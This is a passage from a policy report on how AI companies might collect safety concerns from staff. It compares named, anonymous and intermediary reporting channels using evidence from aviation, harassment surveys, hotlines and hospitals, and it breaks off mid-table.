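The annual report also does not separate signed tips from unsigned ones, so it is unclear whether the two filers who sent the most tips signed them. If they did, that would show a limit of attestation, because the threat of prosecution for lying does not deter someone who sincerely believes thousands of weak suspicions.

The number of awards is a poor measure of how many tips were useful. An award comes only after a case has ended, so many of the 48 people must have sent their tips years earlier, and dividing 48 by 27,000 (about 0.2%) does not give the share of tips that were useful. Useful tips can also earn nothing. In fiscal 2025 the SEC credited one whistleblower with saving its staff a significant amount of time, but made no payment because it had not yet collected any money in the case. The fall in total awards does not show that tips got worse either. The law firm Phillips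 & Cohen notes that a single award of about $98 million, shared by two people, made up more than a third of the 2024 total.

The SEC can permanently bar people from the programme for filing frivolous claims for awards, but this power doesn't cover tips. It barred five people in fiscal 2025. When a case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice and people can apply for a share. Someone who makes three or more applications that are frivolous, or that have no plausible connection between their tip and the case, can lose the right to take part. A person who sends 6,000 tips a year but never applies for an award would not trigger the bar.

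An AI company with such a correspondent would mainly need to recognise that the messages came from the same person. A name would make that easy, but a two-way anonymous mailbox would also work as long as the sender kept using the same one.

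## The case for giving a name only to an intermediary

A reporter can also give her name to one organisation and have it pass only the facts to another. The intermediary asks her questions, checks what it can, and removes anything that would identify her. A lawyer who files a tip with the SEC for an anonymous client does this for one person at a time. NASA has done it for aviation since 1976.

Supporters of this arrangement accept that many reporters are afraid to give their names to an employer or a regulator, and that investigators need someone to question. A two-way anonymous mailbox partly meets both needs. An intermediary can also confirm that the reporter is a pilot or an employee, and can spot details that would identify her, such as the name of a folder that few people can open.

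### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington, and hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

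AOPA's *Secret is safe*, an article from an American pilots' association, adds that the other airline, United, had also warned the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Linda Connell, a former director of NASA's reporting system, told AOPA that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". The FAA knew who had sent the warning, but nothing came of it.

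The FAA started its own reporting programme in spring 1975 and, according to AOPA, received no reports in the first six months. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their certificates, and the pilots' union told the agency that a reporting system would not work if the FAA received the reports. The FAA therefore agreed to pay NASA to receive and analyse them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and received about 400 reports a month at first.

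This suggests that the recipient matters, but the FAA also gave strong immunity to people who reported, at its deputy administrator's insistence. The increase could be due to NASA, the immunity or both. The figure of zero also comes from an account published more than 40 years later.

### From the form to the database

Anyone can report to ASRS, on paper or online. There are separate forms for groups such as pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. The top part of each form, called the identification strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details, and the rest describes what happened. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) set out what NASA does with it:

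1. NASA stamps the report with the date, and two analysts screen it within five working days.
2. If the report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the accident investigators and the FAA. In both cases the reporter's name goes with it.
3. If the report describes a current hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an alert to an organisation that can fix it.
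4. Analysts choose some reports for detailed study and may telephone the reporter to clear something up.
5. NASA returns the stamped strip to the reporter and keeps no copy.
6. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved, add the report to a public database, and destroy the original.

Even the airport may appear in the database only as "ZZZ". The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

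An ASRS report therefore starts out confidential and becomes anonymous once ASRS returns the identification strip to the reporter. This works well for an incident that one telephone call can explain, but it would work less well for the missing pathogen test, because an investigator who found a contradiction two months later would have nobody to ask.

A receipt like the returned strip would also help the engineer show that she had made the report if she sued over retaliation. She could keep it private until then, though it would not prove that her manager knew about the report.

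### Immunity and its limits

The FAA has promised not to seek ASRS reports. A federal regulation also bars it from using them to punish anyone, unless they concern crimes or accidents, which NASA tells people not to report on the form.

The FAA can still act on a violation that it discovers in some other way. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace and a controller sees it on radar. The FAA may record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

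- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she is unqualified.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she reported it to NASA within 10 days of the event, or of when she should have known about it.

The strip is her proof for the last condition.

About 42% of reports don't involve a broken rule, according to AOPA, so the people who file them don't need immunity. Immunity may explain much of the other 58%, but it cannot be the only reason people use the system.

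ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), a bulletin for business and charter operators, gives an average of 11,000 a month for the first half of 2025, and NASA says the monthly figure now generally exceeds 10,000. The total also depends on how much people fly, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that pilots have become more afraid to report. The total fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many aircraft.

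Around 2018, NASA's reporting system had 28 full-time and part-time staff, about one for every 3,400 reports a year. The staff can handle that many because they sort and describe incidents instead of investigating them. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, but its alerts do lead to repairs. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" that marks a closed stretch of pavement. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. It acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

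### CHIRP

Britain has had a similar system, the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP), since 1982. *What is the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme*, a page from the British aviation regulator, the CAA, describes CHIRP as a charity funded by the CAA and the maritime industry, and as "confidential (but not anonymous)".

CHIRP stays involved in a case longer than NASA does. According to CHIRP's *What we do*, staff acknowledge the report and discuss it with the reporter by email, letter or telephone. If the reporter agrees, staff raise the concern with the relevant organisation without identifying details, then tell the reporter what the organisation did. They delete the reporter's personal details only when they close the case, and the reporter can still get back in touch afterwards by quoting a reference number.

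Because CHIRP needs the reporter's consent, a reporter who became frightened could stop it from passing on a serious warning, even one that left out her name. NASA's published procedure has no consent step, and NASA sends urgent alerts as soon as it has removed the identifying details.

CHIRP's *Aviation Programme* explains that CHIRP does not normally accept anonymous reports "because they cannot be validated". CHIRP validates a report mainly by discussing it with the person who sent it, and staff could do much of that through a two-way anonymous mailbox. But they could not easily confirm that the person was a pilot. That matters when CHIRP may have only the reporter's word, as with complaints about fatigue or pressure from managers. It matters much less for the missing test, since anyone with access to the server can look for the results.

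CHIRP recommends that people report to their employer first if they feel able to, because the employer can usually respond faster. It describes itself as a route for people who fear retribution, have already tried the formal channels without success, or had a near miss too minor for a formal report.

### Information escrow

An intermediary can also keep a report sealed until a set condition is met, such as a second report about the same matter. Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed this in *Information Escrows* for students whom professors had sexually harassed. A student would deposit an account with an independent service. If another student named the same professor, the service would send both accounts to the university.

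No student would then have to speak first and face disbelief or retaliation alone. The second account would also be stronger evidence than a complaint made after the first became public, because its author could not have seen the first account and copied it.

Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where each harasser had one to four victims and 10% of victims would complain directly. Adding an escrow raised a harasser's average chance of investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%, although nearly 75% of deposits were never matched. Most of the inputs were guesses that they got by informally asking professors and students, so the simulation shows how an escrow could help but not by how much.

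An escrow could also do harm, because some people who would have complained directly deposit their complaints instead, and some of those deposits stay sealed forever. In the simulation, the benefit disappeared when about 30% of direct complainants switched to the escrow. When Ayres and Unkovic assumed that 70% of victims would complain directly, the escrow slightly reduced the number of investigations. Requiring three matching deposits left 97% of deposits sealed.

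The same thing can happen at an AI company. Suppose three people each know part of what happened to the pathogen test. The engineer knows that the results are missing. A tester knows that his manager moved him to other work the week before the test was due. A release coordinator knows that someone changed the checklist to "complete" at midnight before the launch. Each fact alone could have an innocent explanation, but any two together would be hard to ignore.

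If each of the three has a 5% chance of reporting directly, independently of the others, the company has a 14% chance of hearing from at least one. Now suppose an escrow opens when it has two deposits. Each person has a 30% chance of using it, and anyone who would have reported directly uses it instead. The chance of at least two deposits is about 22%, and the investigator would start with two facts instead of one. But if each person had a 10% chance of reporting directly, the company would have a 27% chance of hearing from at least one without the escrow, so the escrow would make things worse. An escrow that required all three deposits would open less than 3% of the time.

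It may also open too late. Say the engineer makes her deposit on March 2, a few days after the release, and the tester makes his on April 9. Her warning sits unread for 38 days while people use a model that may be dangerous. A one-line email could have started an inquiry on March 2.

To reduce this problem, Ayres and Unkovic would let people release their own deposits at any time, though not withdraw them for the first year or two. That helps only if the depositor realises the matter is urgent, and the engineer may not, with only a third of the evidence. An AI escrow would therefore need someone to read each deposit when it arrives and, if it seems urgent, advise the depositor to release it.

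Matching reports is also harder in AI. An intermediary can match two students' reports when both name the same professor, but the engineer, the tester and the coordinator may not be accusing anyone, and could file the same problem under software, biology and record-keeping respectively.

### Psst's safe

Psst, a non-profit that tries to match potential whistleblowers with like-minded colleagues, runs something close to an escrow for technology and government workers. TIME reported its launch in January 2025. Workers can deposit information without having the whole story or knowing whether anyone broke a law.

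Psst says that its software encrypts each deposit and that only its legal team has the key. The company's name and the depositor's area of work stay readable so that the team can look for matches. Depositors can ask to talk to a lawyer straight away, and Psst aims to arrange a meeting within five days. They can also ask to be contacted only if there is a match. When there is one, the lawyers speak to each person separately, and neither learns who the other is unless they later choose to work together. People can also deposit anonymously if they leave an email address that does not identify them.

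The engineer could use Psst's safe without giving anyone her name, so Psst is as much a two-way anonymous channel as an intermediary that knows its reporters. Unlike NASA, it passes nothing on unless the depositor decides to go ahead. If she does, its lawyers can help her approach a regulator, Congress or a journalist.

Depositors have to trust Psst not to open a sealed deposit early, because its lawyers hold the key. *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, describes a prototype that would reduce the need for this trust. It encrypts each report, splits it into fragments and stores them on independent servers, which release the fragments only when enough reports arrive about the same company and type of issue. The lab's *Selfhood in the Shadows* also includes a check that each depositor is a genuine insider, because a company could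 otherwise submit a false report to unseal a real one. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reports that Psst's staff were still doing the matching themselves in August 2025.

Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including deposits from 55 people in a test version of the safe. It had found at least one match, its co-founder Jennifer Gibson told GIJN. One match is unsurprising when 55 people are spread across many companies and agencies, but it leaves matching almost untested. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer immediately, and the vast majority of new clients wanted to stay anonymous.

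### Third Opinion

AIWI helps people at an earlier stage, when they don't yet know whether they have anything to report. Its *Third Opinion* describes a free service that puts an insider's question to independent experts. The insider sends the question through Tor, without confidential information or anything that would identify them or their company. AIWI's staff help reword it, often in an anonymous call, then find suitable experts and relay their answers. The staff won't act on a question without the insider's consent, and they delete the conversation after 21 days without activity.

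In AIWI's own example, Tom is worried that his lab does not publish its safety test results. He first asks whether his lab should publish them. After the call, the question becomes under what circumstances any lab should publish such results, and what leading labs have done before. Researchers answer over the next three weeks, and Tom uses their answers to argue for a change inside his lab.

The engineer could ask when, if ever, it is safe to rely on a pathogen test of an earlier model. If the experts said almost never, she would have better grounds for a reasonable belief that something was wrong. But they could not tell her whether the results were on a server she can't open. Three weeks is also a long time to wait if the model is already public.

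The launch announcement, *Launching Third Opinion*, says the idea followed conversations with more than 50 people in the field. It argues that companies benefit too, because people who can check a worry privately have less reason to leak it. There appear to be no public figures on how many people have used the service.

### Whether aviation's system would work for AI

Aviation's immunity depends on the FAA's power to punish pilots. Eisenbraun points out in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that the FAA both makes the rules and penalises people who break them, so it can spare pilots the punishment they fear. AI engineers need no licence, and the retaliation they fear comes mainly from their employers. The law can forbid employers from dismissing engineers in retaliation, but a regulator cannot waive a dismissal as it would its own penalty.

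Immunity wouldn't help the engineer, who has broken no rule, but it could matter a great deal to the colleague who marked the test "complete" by mistake. He probably knows more than she does about what happened. A company could adopt the FAA's terms and promise not to discipline anyone who reports their own honest error within 10 days.

Aviation reports are also easier to make anonymous than AI reports. Over half may involve a broken rule, often the reporter's own mistake, and many of the rest concern things that many crews see, such as glare from a solar power plant. NASA can send an alert about an airport that thousands of pilots use without revealing who reported the problem. An AI report is more likely to concern a decision by the reporter's employer about a model that is still in use. Nobody can act on the report if the intermediary removes the names of the company and the model, but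 if it leaves them in, the company may look for the reporter among the few people who had access to the results.

An AI version of ASRS would therefore be more useful for lessons that apply to several companies. If one company's release checklist had allowed results from the wrong version of a model, an intermediary could warn every developer to review its own checklist, without saying where the mistake happened. Nobody gave other airlines' pilots such a warning before the TWA crash. For a danger at one company, CHIRP's approach of taking up each case separately would work better, but it would protect the engineer less than it protects a pilot at a large airline.

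The intermediary would also need experts. NASA's analysts include retired controllers and active and retired pilots, with more than 600 years of experience between them. AI is a young field, so it has few retired specialists, and many of the people who understand tests for dangerous capabilities work for the companies concerned or own shares in them. But the workload would be small. If the companies covered had 10,000 staff who reported at NAVEX's median rate, the intermediary would receive about 165 reports a year, few enough for an analyst to speak to every reporter.

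Secure storage and legal protection would be harder to arrange. Commercial hotline providers already act as intermediaries between reporters and AI companies, but the companies are their clients. NASA can protect reporters because the FAA has agreed not to ask for their names and because NASA soon no longer has them. Psst relies on encryption and on the legal privilege that covers conversations with its lawyers, and promises to fight any attempt to force disclosure. AIWI admits that a court could make it hand over conversations it has not yet deleted, so it asks people to leave out anything confidential. Leaving out confidential details works for a general question, but not for a report that someone has to investigate.

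A government that wanted an intermediary for AI safety reports would probably have to pass a law that stopped regulators and companies from obtaining reporters' names, including through a lawsuit over leaked secrets. It should not copy the ASRS rule on crimes without changes, because under that rule the intermediary would have to give prosecutors the name of anyone who reported a crime at their company, even if the reporter had no part in the crime. The intermediary could instead send prosecutors the facts without the name and let the reporter decide whether to come forward.

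## Do easier and safer forms bring more reports?

People who want open channels and people who want an intermediary both expect that some employees who now keep quiet would speak up if it were easier or safer. If they are wrong, relaxing a requirement brings in no new reports and makes the existing ones harder to check. The strongest evidence comes from a telephone survey of garment workers in Bangladesh about harassment.

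### The Bangladesh experiment

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 2,245 workers at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer. Interviewers called workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For each type of harassment, the interviewer read out a list of acts and the worker gave one yes or no answer for the whole list. About four-fifths of the workers were women, and more than 90% of the managers were men.

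All the workers were promised confidentiality. Boudreau and colleagues then randomly varied three features of the survey. They protected some workers' answers with "hard garbling" (explained below). With some, the interviewer first chatted about family and hobbies to build trust. With others, the interviewer left out questions about the production line and the supervisor's name.

Under hard garbling, the survey system keeps every "yes" and randomly changes a fixed share of "no" answers to "yes". Here the share was one in five, and the interviewer explained the system before asking about harassment. If a supervisor saw the records, a worker marked "yes" could claim that she had said "no" and the system had changed her answer.

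The company can still work out how many people said yes. Suppose 1,000 workers take the survey, of whom 100 answer "yes" and 900 answer "no". The system changes 180 of the 900, so the records show 280 "yes" answers, or 28%. To recover the true share, subtract the rate at which the system changes answers, then divide by one minus that rate:

(0.28 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.10

This gives the 10% who really said yes. But someone looking at one worker's record learns much less. Only 100 of the 280 people marked "yes" really said yes, so there is a 36% chance that a worker marked "yes" did.

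In an older method, which Warner proposed in 1965, the respondent does the randomising. She might roll a die in private, say "yes" if it shows 1 or 2, and otherwise tell the truth. But a frightened person can ignore the die and say "no", and if everyone does that, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. Hard garbling avoids this because the system changes the answers, though workers have to trust that it does what the interviewer says.

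| | Threats | Physical harassment | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes in the ordinary survey | 9.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Change with hard garbling | +4.5 points | +4.4 points | +4.8 points |
| Change with rapport-building | +1.1 points | −0.9 points | +1.9 points |
| Change without team questions | +1.0 point | +2.8 points | +0.5 points |

Only the changes from garbling are clearly larger than chance would produce. They are better judged in percentage points than as relative increases, which are 290% for physical harassment and 271% for sexual harassment. In the comparison group of roughly 400 workers, 1.5% is about six people, so a few more or fewer would change the relative increase a great deal.

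Even those estimates are uncertain. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024) later presented nearly identical ones, under the same title, with wider margins of error. The true increase for physical harassment could plausibly be from 0.7 to 8.1 points. An increase of 0.7 points would still raise the number of workers who say yes by more than 40%.

The workers had on average less than seven years of schooling and may have been confused by the explanation, so the interviewers asked two questions to check their understanding. About 9% of workers in the garbled group got at least one wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues counted all of those workers as having said "no", the increases shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points.

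Alternatively, the explanation may have made the researchers seem more trustworthy in general. To test this, the interviewers asked everyone another sensitive question, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave, without garbling the answers. The workers who had heard about garbling were no more likely than the others to say yes. This suggests that they responded to the protection itself, though Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge they cannot settle the matter. They suggest a further trial using the same reassuring words but changing only one answer in 100.

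Some of the extra "yes" answers could also be false accusations by workers hoping to take a supervisor's job. Factories informally expect supervisors to have at least eight years of schooling, so false accusations should be more common among workers who meet that standard. There was no consistent difference between these workers and the others.

### What the experiment shows about ordinary channels

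The workers who disclosed harassment in the ungarbled survey also said whether they had reported it inside the factory. From their answers, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that about 1.0% of workers would have reported physical harassment to the company. The true share of workers harassed, estimated from the garbled survey, was 5.7%. If workers who hid the harassment from the interviewer had not told the factory either, about one victim in six had reported it. For threats and sexual harassment, the figure was about one in four.

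This is good evidence that a channel can miss most of the people who have something to report. It is weaker evidence about what would get them to report, because answering an interviewer's question takes much less initiative than filing a report. The interviewer telephoned the worker and asked about specific acts, and the worker could answer in one word. The engineer with the missing pathogen test would have to find the channel and describe the problem herself.

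The disappointing result for the team questions does not show that anonymity is useless, because the workers knew the caller could identify them whether or not they named their supervisor. The researchers had obtained the workers' telephone numbers from the company's personnel department. Leaving out one field makes little difference when the recipient can fill it in from other records. An AI company that removes the name box from its form but requires staff to log in should expect a similar result.

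Building rapport seemed to increase reports of sexual harassment among women and reduce them among men, possibly because all the interviewers were women, but the differences could be due to chance. There was better evidence that the protections work better in combination, since workers who got garbling, rapport and no team questions reported more threats than the separate effects would predict. The pattern was similar for physical and sexual harassment, but the evidence was too weak to be sure.

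The experiment is also relevant to information escrows, which hold each report until a matching one arrives. In teams where at least one worker disclosed sexual harassment in the garbled survey, the chance that a second did was only 8%, compared with 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that an escrow would be unlikely to help such isolated victims, and that a rule requiring two complaints would miss most cases.

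That conclusion may be too strong. The calculation used an average of about seven surveyed workers per team, while a whole team had about 53. If 5.7% of workers suffered physical harassment, a team of 53 would have about three victims. An escrow open to the whole team would therefore find matches more often than the survey did, if the victims were willing to use it. The more relevant number for the engineer is how many people know about the missing test, which may be only one.

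### Why acting on every report can silence people

Garbling can leave the company better informed, even though it deliberately worsens the information the company receives. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) explains why. It models someone who may be misbehaving, someone who could report it, and someone in charge who could intervene. The possible wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate against the possible reporter if an intervention follows.

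If the person in charge intervenes only after a report, the wrongdoer can tell from any intervention that someone reported him. He can then threaten to retaliate only when there is an intervention. If the threat keeps everyone from reporting, he never has to carry it out. So a company that follows up every report, and does nothing otherwise, may receive no reports.

Boudreau and colleagues put the worker's side of this into a formula. A worker who has suffered harassment says "yes" if

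a + (1 − g) × (b − p × K) ≥ 0

Here *a* is the satisfaction of speaking up, *b* is the good she expects the report to do, and *g* is the share of "no" answers that the system changes. *p* is the chance that her recorded answer leaks, and *K* is the harm she would suffer if it did. *K* is larger when a recorded "yes" is more likely to be genuine.

Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 1, the chance of a leak is 10%, and the harm from a leaked "yes" that is known to be genuine is 40. Without garbling, she gets 1 + (1 − 4) = −2 and stays silent. Now suppose the system changes one "no" in five to "yes", and a tenth of her colleagues say yes. A recorded "yes" is then genuine only 36% of the time. If the harm falls in proportion, it is about 14, and she gets 1 + 0.8 × (1 − 1.4), or about 0.7, so she speaks even though the chance of a leak hasn't changed.

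In this formula, garbling helps her by making her "yes" less incriminating and by making silence less safe, because the system might record her "no" as a "yes" anyway. The second effect could be unfair to people who have nothing to report. Two weeks after the main survey, however, the researchers found no sign that garbling had harmed workers' mental health or job satisfaction.

A company can do something similar with its investigations. Suppose an AI company checks the safety-test records of a release only when somebody reports a problem. A release manager who hears about a check then knows that one of the few people with access has talked. Now suppose the company also checks one in five of the other releases at random. If it receives reports about one release in ten, it will check 28 of every 100 releases, 10 because of a report and 18 at random. Almost two-thirds of the checks will involve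 no report, so a manager who punished someone after every check would usually punish a person who had said nothing.

Muço (2019), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, asks whether random audits encourage people to report corruption. Audits could give whistleblowers plausible deniability and make it more likely that someone listens to them. In an AI company, random checks might also find skipped tests that nobody had noticed. To preserve deniability, the company would have to check often enough for a check to seem routine, and investigators would have to avoid questions that only the reporter could have prompted.

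According to the theory, organizations should start with mild consequences, add enough noise that people are willing to complain, and then increase enforcement while keeping reports just as deniable. The Bangladesh experiment tested only the first part, because a "yes" merely changed a total that the company's executives would see. Boudreau and colleagues warn that managers may retaliate more harshly once they understand the system, and that workers may start to accuse innocent supervisors. If the number of "yes" answers then fell, it could mean less harassment or more intimidation.

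Noise also limits what a company can fairly do with a report. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) suggests training for the manager, a more thorough annual review or a new team for the worker, but says dismissing a manager would need further investigation. This limit matters less for many AI safety concerns. For example, looking for a missing test result harms nobody, so a 36% chance that the concern is genuine is enough reason to look.

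### Experiments with anonymous hotlines

Adding an anonymous hotline, a more familiar change than garbling, could bring in people who would otherwise stay silent. It could also lead people who would have given their names to report anonymously instead, which would make them harder for the company to question.

Kaplan and Schultz (2007), in *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*, tested this with evening MBA students who averaged more than eight years of work experience. The students read three short cases and rated how likely they would be to report each one, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). Some could report under their own names to management or the internal audit department. Others could also use an anonymous hotline run by an independent company. Kaplan and Schultz analysed responses from 73 students, after excluding 17 who answered incorrectly when asked whom the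 audit department reported to.

With the hotline available, the average rating for reporting to management fell from 5.6 to 4.8. Ratings for the audit department also fell in two of the three cases. The hotline averaged 4.1, although students thought it was safer. On a nine-point scale of how much reporting would hurt them personally, they rated an anonymous report 3.7 and a named report 6.6. Kaplan and Schultz concluded that the hotline had reduced intentions to report across all channels.

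The averages do not quite support this conclusion. If one student rates management 7 and the hotline 2, and another does the opposite, each channel averages only 4.5, yet both students would almost certainly report. To find out whether a hotline reduces reporting, a study has to count the people who would use at least one channel. The experiment is better evidence that some reports would move to the hotline than that the total would fall.

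The answers also depended on the kind of problem. In two cases the student's own boss was apparently committing fraud, and the students who had a hotline liked it about as much as going over the boss's head. In the third case, which was more like the engineer's, a computer specialist overheard outside consultants describe the tests of a new system as terrible, but the lead consultant later insisted that they had gone well. Here the students strongly preferred to tell management even when they could use the hotline, rating management 5.8 and the hotline 2.6.

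If this carries over, an anonymous channel matters most when the problem is the reporter's manager. An employee who has a puzzling technical result and trusts her manager will probably ask him about it. The Anthropic employee who expected to raise any concern on Slack fits this pattern.

These answers describe what people would do in an imaginary company, where a student risks nothing by choosing the brave option. Later experiments by Kaplan, Pany and colleagues have the same limit, because they measured intentions to report fraud. *An examination of the effects of procedural safeguards* varied the protections around a hotline, and *An examination of anonymous and non-anonymous fraud reporting channels* told participants what had happened to an earlier whistleblower. Fear probably influences such answers less than it influences a real decision, so the experiments could understate the value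 of anonymity to someone with a job to lose.

Kaplan and Schultz cite one survey of real behaviour, in which 23% of whistleblowers in the US federal government had used an anonymous channel. The survey shows that many people will report under their own names, but not how many of the 23% would have stayed silent if they had been required to give their names.

### Hospital incident reports

Hospitals ask staff to report errors and near misses, and they have tried many kinds of form. Their data have an advantage over the experiments because they cover reports that people actually filed. But hospitals usually change several other things along with the form.

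In the survey behind *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait* (2021), 77.4% of health-care staff had filed no incident report in the previous 12 months. Two common deterrents were the lack of feedback after a report, cited by 31.3%, and the length and complexity of the form, cited by 30.3%. In an earlier Kuwaiti survey, 38.1% thought the forms were complex.

About three in ten staff say the form puts them off reporting. Probably fewer would report more if it were shorter, because a long form is also an easy excuse for someone who is busy or afraid. A shorter form also wouldn't encourage staff who expect no answer.

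Two regional Australian hospitals increased the number of reports by educating staff, offering them more ways to report, changing how they managed reports and giving more feedback, according to *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, a 2015 systematic review. Reporting rates rose significantly among both nurses and doctors in many departments. Because the hospitals made all four changes, the increase cannot be credited to the new ways of reporting alone.

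The same review describes a survey of Australian anaesthesiologists, 75% of whom agreed that anonymous reporting would help. Respondents said the same of feedback, role models, legal protection and clear guidelines, so the survey is little help in choosing between these measures.

*Major sources of critical incidents in intensive care* (2011) describes two very different reporting forms used in a 13-bed intensive care unit. In July 2002 the unit introduced a one-page paper form that was mostly blank space for a description. Staff did not have to classify the incident and could leave out their names. From late 2005 they could instead use the hospital's electronic system, which had menus as well as free text and directed them to classify each incident's severity. Comparing the number of reports under the two systems would not isolate the effect of paper or menus, because the unit had launched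 the paper form after a campaign encouraging staff to report any hazard, and staff could still use the hospital's older forms alongside it.

The menus make incidents easier to count, but investigators often need the description. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (2025) points out that a first-hand witness can describe the particular conditions that led to an incident, which people might otherwise soon forget. A short form can therefore still be useful if it drops the classifications and keeps the space for a description. The engineer could write "I can only find results for the earlier version" in a few seconds, but deciding whether the incident is "major" or "moderate" might take her much longer.

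Hospital findings may also apply better to small problems than to serious ones. *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting* (2021) compares voluntary reports inside hospitals, which mostly concern minor cases, with mandatory national reports of deaths, where the risk of a lawsuit is high. The hospital practices associated with more reports differed between the two systems. A practice that encourages nurses to report near misses may do little to encourage a report from someone who believes their employer has released a dangerous model.

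### How much could carry over to AI companies

The evidence is strongest for deniability, which led four or five more workers in every hundred to disclose harassment at one company. The effect of an anonymous hotline on the total number of reports is unclear, and some of the people who use one would probably otherwise have reported under their own names. Shorter forms and a wider choice of channels probably help, but the hospital studies don't show by how much. None of these studies tested requiring a signature or documents, so any estimate of how those requirements affect the number of reports is a guess.

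The finding most likely to carry over to AI companies is that fear leads workers to hide problems even from people who promise confidentiality, though the size of the effect may be very different. AI engineers earn far more than garment workers and can often find other work, but they may also have more money at stake in unvested equity. They are more likely to be witnesses than victims. Boudreau and colleagues note that witnesses face the same risk of retaliation but may gain less from reporting, which suggests that protection alone might bring fewer reports from witnesses than from victims.

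Form length may matter less to people who write technical documents for a living. The Anthropic employee who tried out the reporting process had more trouble finding the channel than using it. A link on the release checklist might bring more reports from such staff than removing five fields from the form.

An AI company could use garbling in a yearly survey that asks, for example, "Do you know of a model that we released in the past year without a required safety test?" If 100 of 2,000 staff (5%) say yes, the system would change about 380 of the other answers to yes, and the records would show about 480 yes answers. Random variation in the number of changed answers would typically move the company's estimate by about one percentage point, so the company could tell 5% from zero.

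In a team of 60, the same variation would be about six points, so the results would be useless for finding a problem that three people know about. The company could reduce the variation to about one and a half points by fixing in advance how many of the team's answers the system will set to "yes". But staff would then have less protection if the records leaked, because anyone who knew the fixed number could tell when some of the "yes" answers must be genuine.

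The company-wide result would give an outside estimate of how many people have something to report, which reporting channels lack. If the survey implied that 100 people knew of a skipped test and the channel had received two reports, the directors would know that the channel was failing. They still couldn't tell how many tests the company had skipped, because all 100 people might have the same one in mind.

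Garbling doesn't work for the written report itself. A computer can change a "no" to a "yes", but to hide the engineer's account of a missing test among false ones, it would have to invent plausible stories about other missing tests. Investigators would waste time on those stories, and her real account would still contain the details that point to her. A company could use the survey to decide where to make random checks, and collect the technical account through a two-way channel, where an investigator can ask her which version of the model she means.

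## Are anonymous and unsigned reports less useful?

The extra reports that an anonymous channel brings in help a company only if investigators can use them. Companies confirm a smaller share of anonymous reports than of named ones, and the American workplace-safety regulator often does less about unsigned complaints. But neither comparison is a fair test of whether leaving out a name makes a report less useful, because people choose whether to give their names and the regulator's own rules affect what it finds.

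### Hotline benchmarks

The largest datasets come from firms that sell hotlines. NAVEX's data for 2025 cover 2.37 million reports from organisations that together employ about 77 million people. The figures below are medians across those organisations.

| NAVEX medians | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| Anonymous share of reports | 54% | 55% |
| Substantiation rate, all reports | 46% | 44% |
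| Substantiation rate, named reports | 50% | 50% |
| Substantiation rate, anonymous reports | 33–34% | 34% |
| Anonymous reports whose reporter came back at least once | 26% | 31% |

The *2026 Hotline & Investigation Management Benchmark Report* (2026) from Ethico, a NAVEX competitor, gives a substantiation rate of 55% and says that 68% of reporters identified themselves. The remaining 32% were anonymous, far below NAVEX's 55%, but the two firms may count differently. NAVEX's 55% describes the typical organisation, and large organisations, which account for many of the reports, tend to have a lower anonymous share. NAVEX also publishes the anonymous share for each subject, and weighting these shares by subject frequency suggests that only about 28% of all reports in its data were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another provider, gives its own anonymous share as 56%.

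These firms have a commercial reason to present hotline reports as credible, and their customers are not a random sample of employers. Reporters also chose whether to give their names, and those who withheld them may have seen different things or worked for worse managers. The 16-point gap between named and anonymous reports is small compared with the differences between employers. Substantiation rates range from 8% to 83% across the middle 80% of organisations in NAVEX's data, and ASIC found large differences among Australian companies too.

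### Four explanations for the gap

Anonymous reporters may make weaker claims, perhaps because they face no consequences for passing on a rumour. They may also report on subjects that are harder to prove. Investigators may be unable to ask them questions, or may try less hard when a report has no name on it.

A rough calculation from NAVEX's figures suggests that differences in subject account for about a third of the gap in substantiation rates between named and anonymous reports. In 2025, 43% of reports about incivility at work were anonymous, compared with 8% of reports about data privacy. Investigators substantiated 48% of the incivility reports and 74% of the privacy ones. If anonymity made no difference within any subject, the mix of subjects alone would produce rates of about 54% for named reports and 49% for anonymous ones.

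The route by which a report arrives could explain more of it.

| Route, NAVEX 2025 | Share of all reports | Anonymous (median) | Substantiated (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
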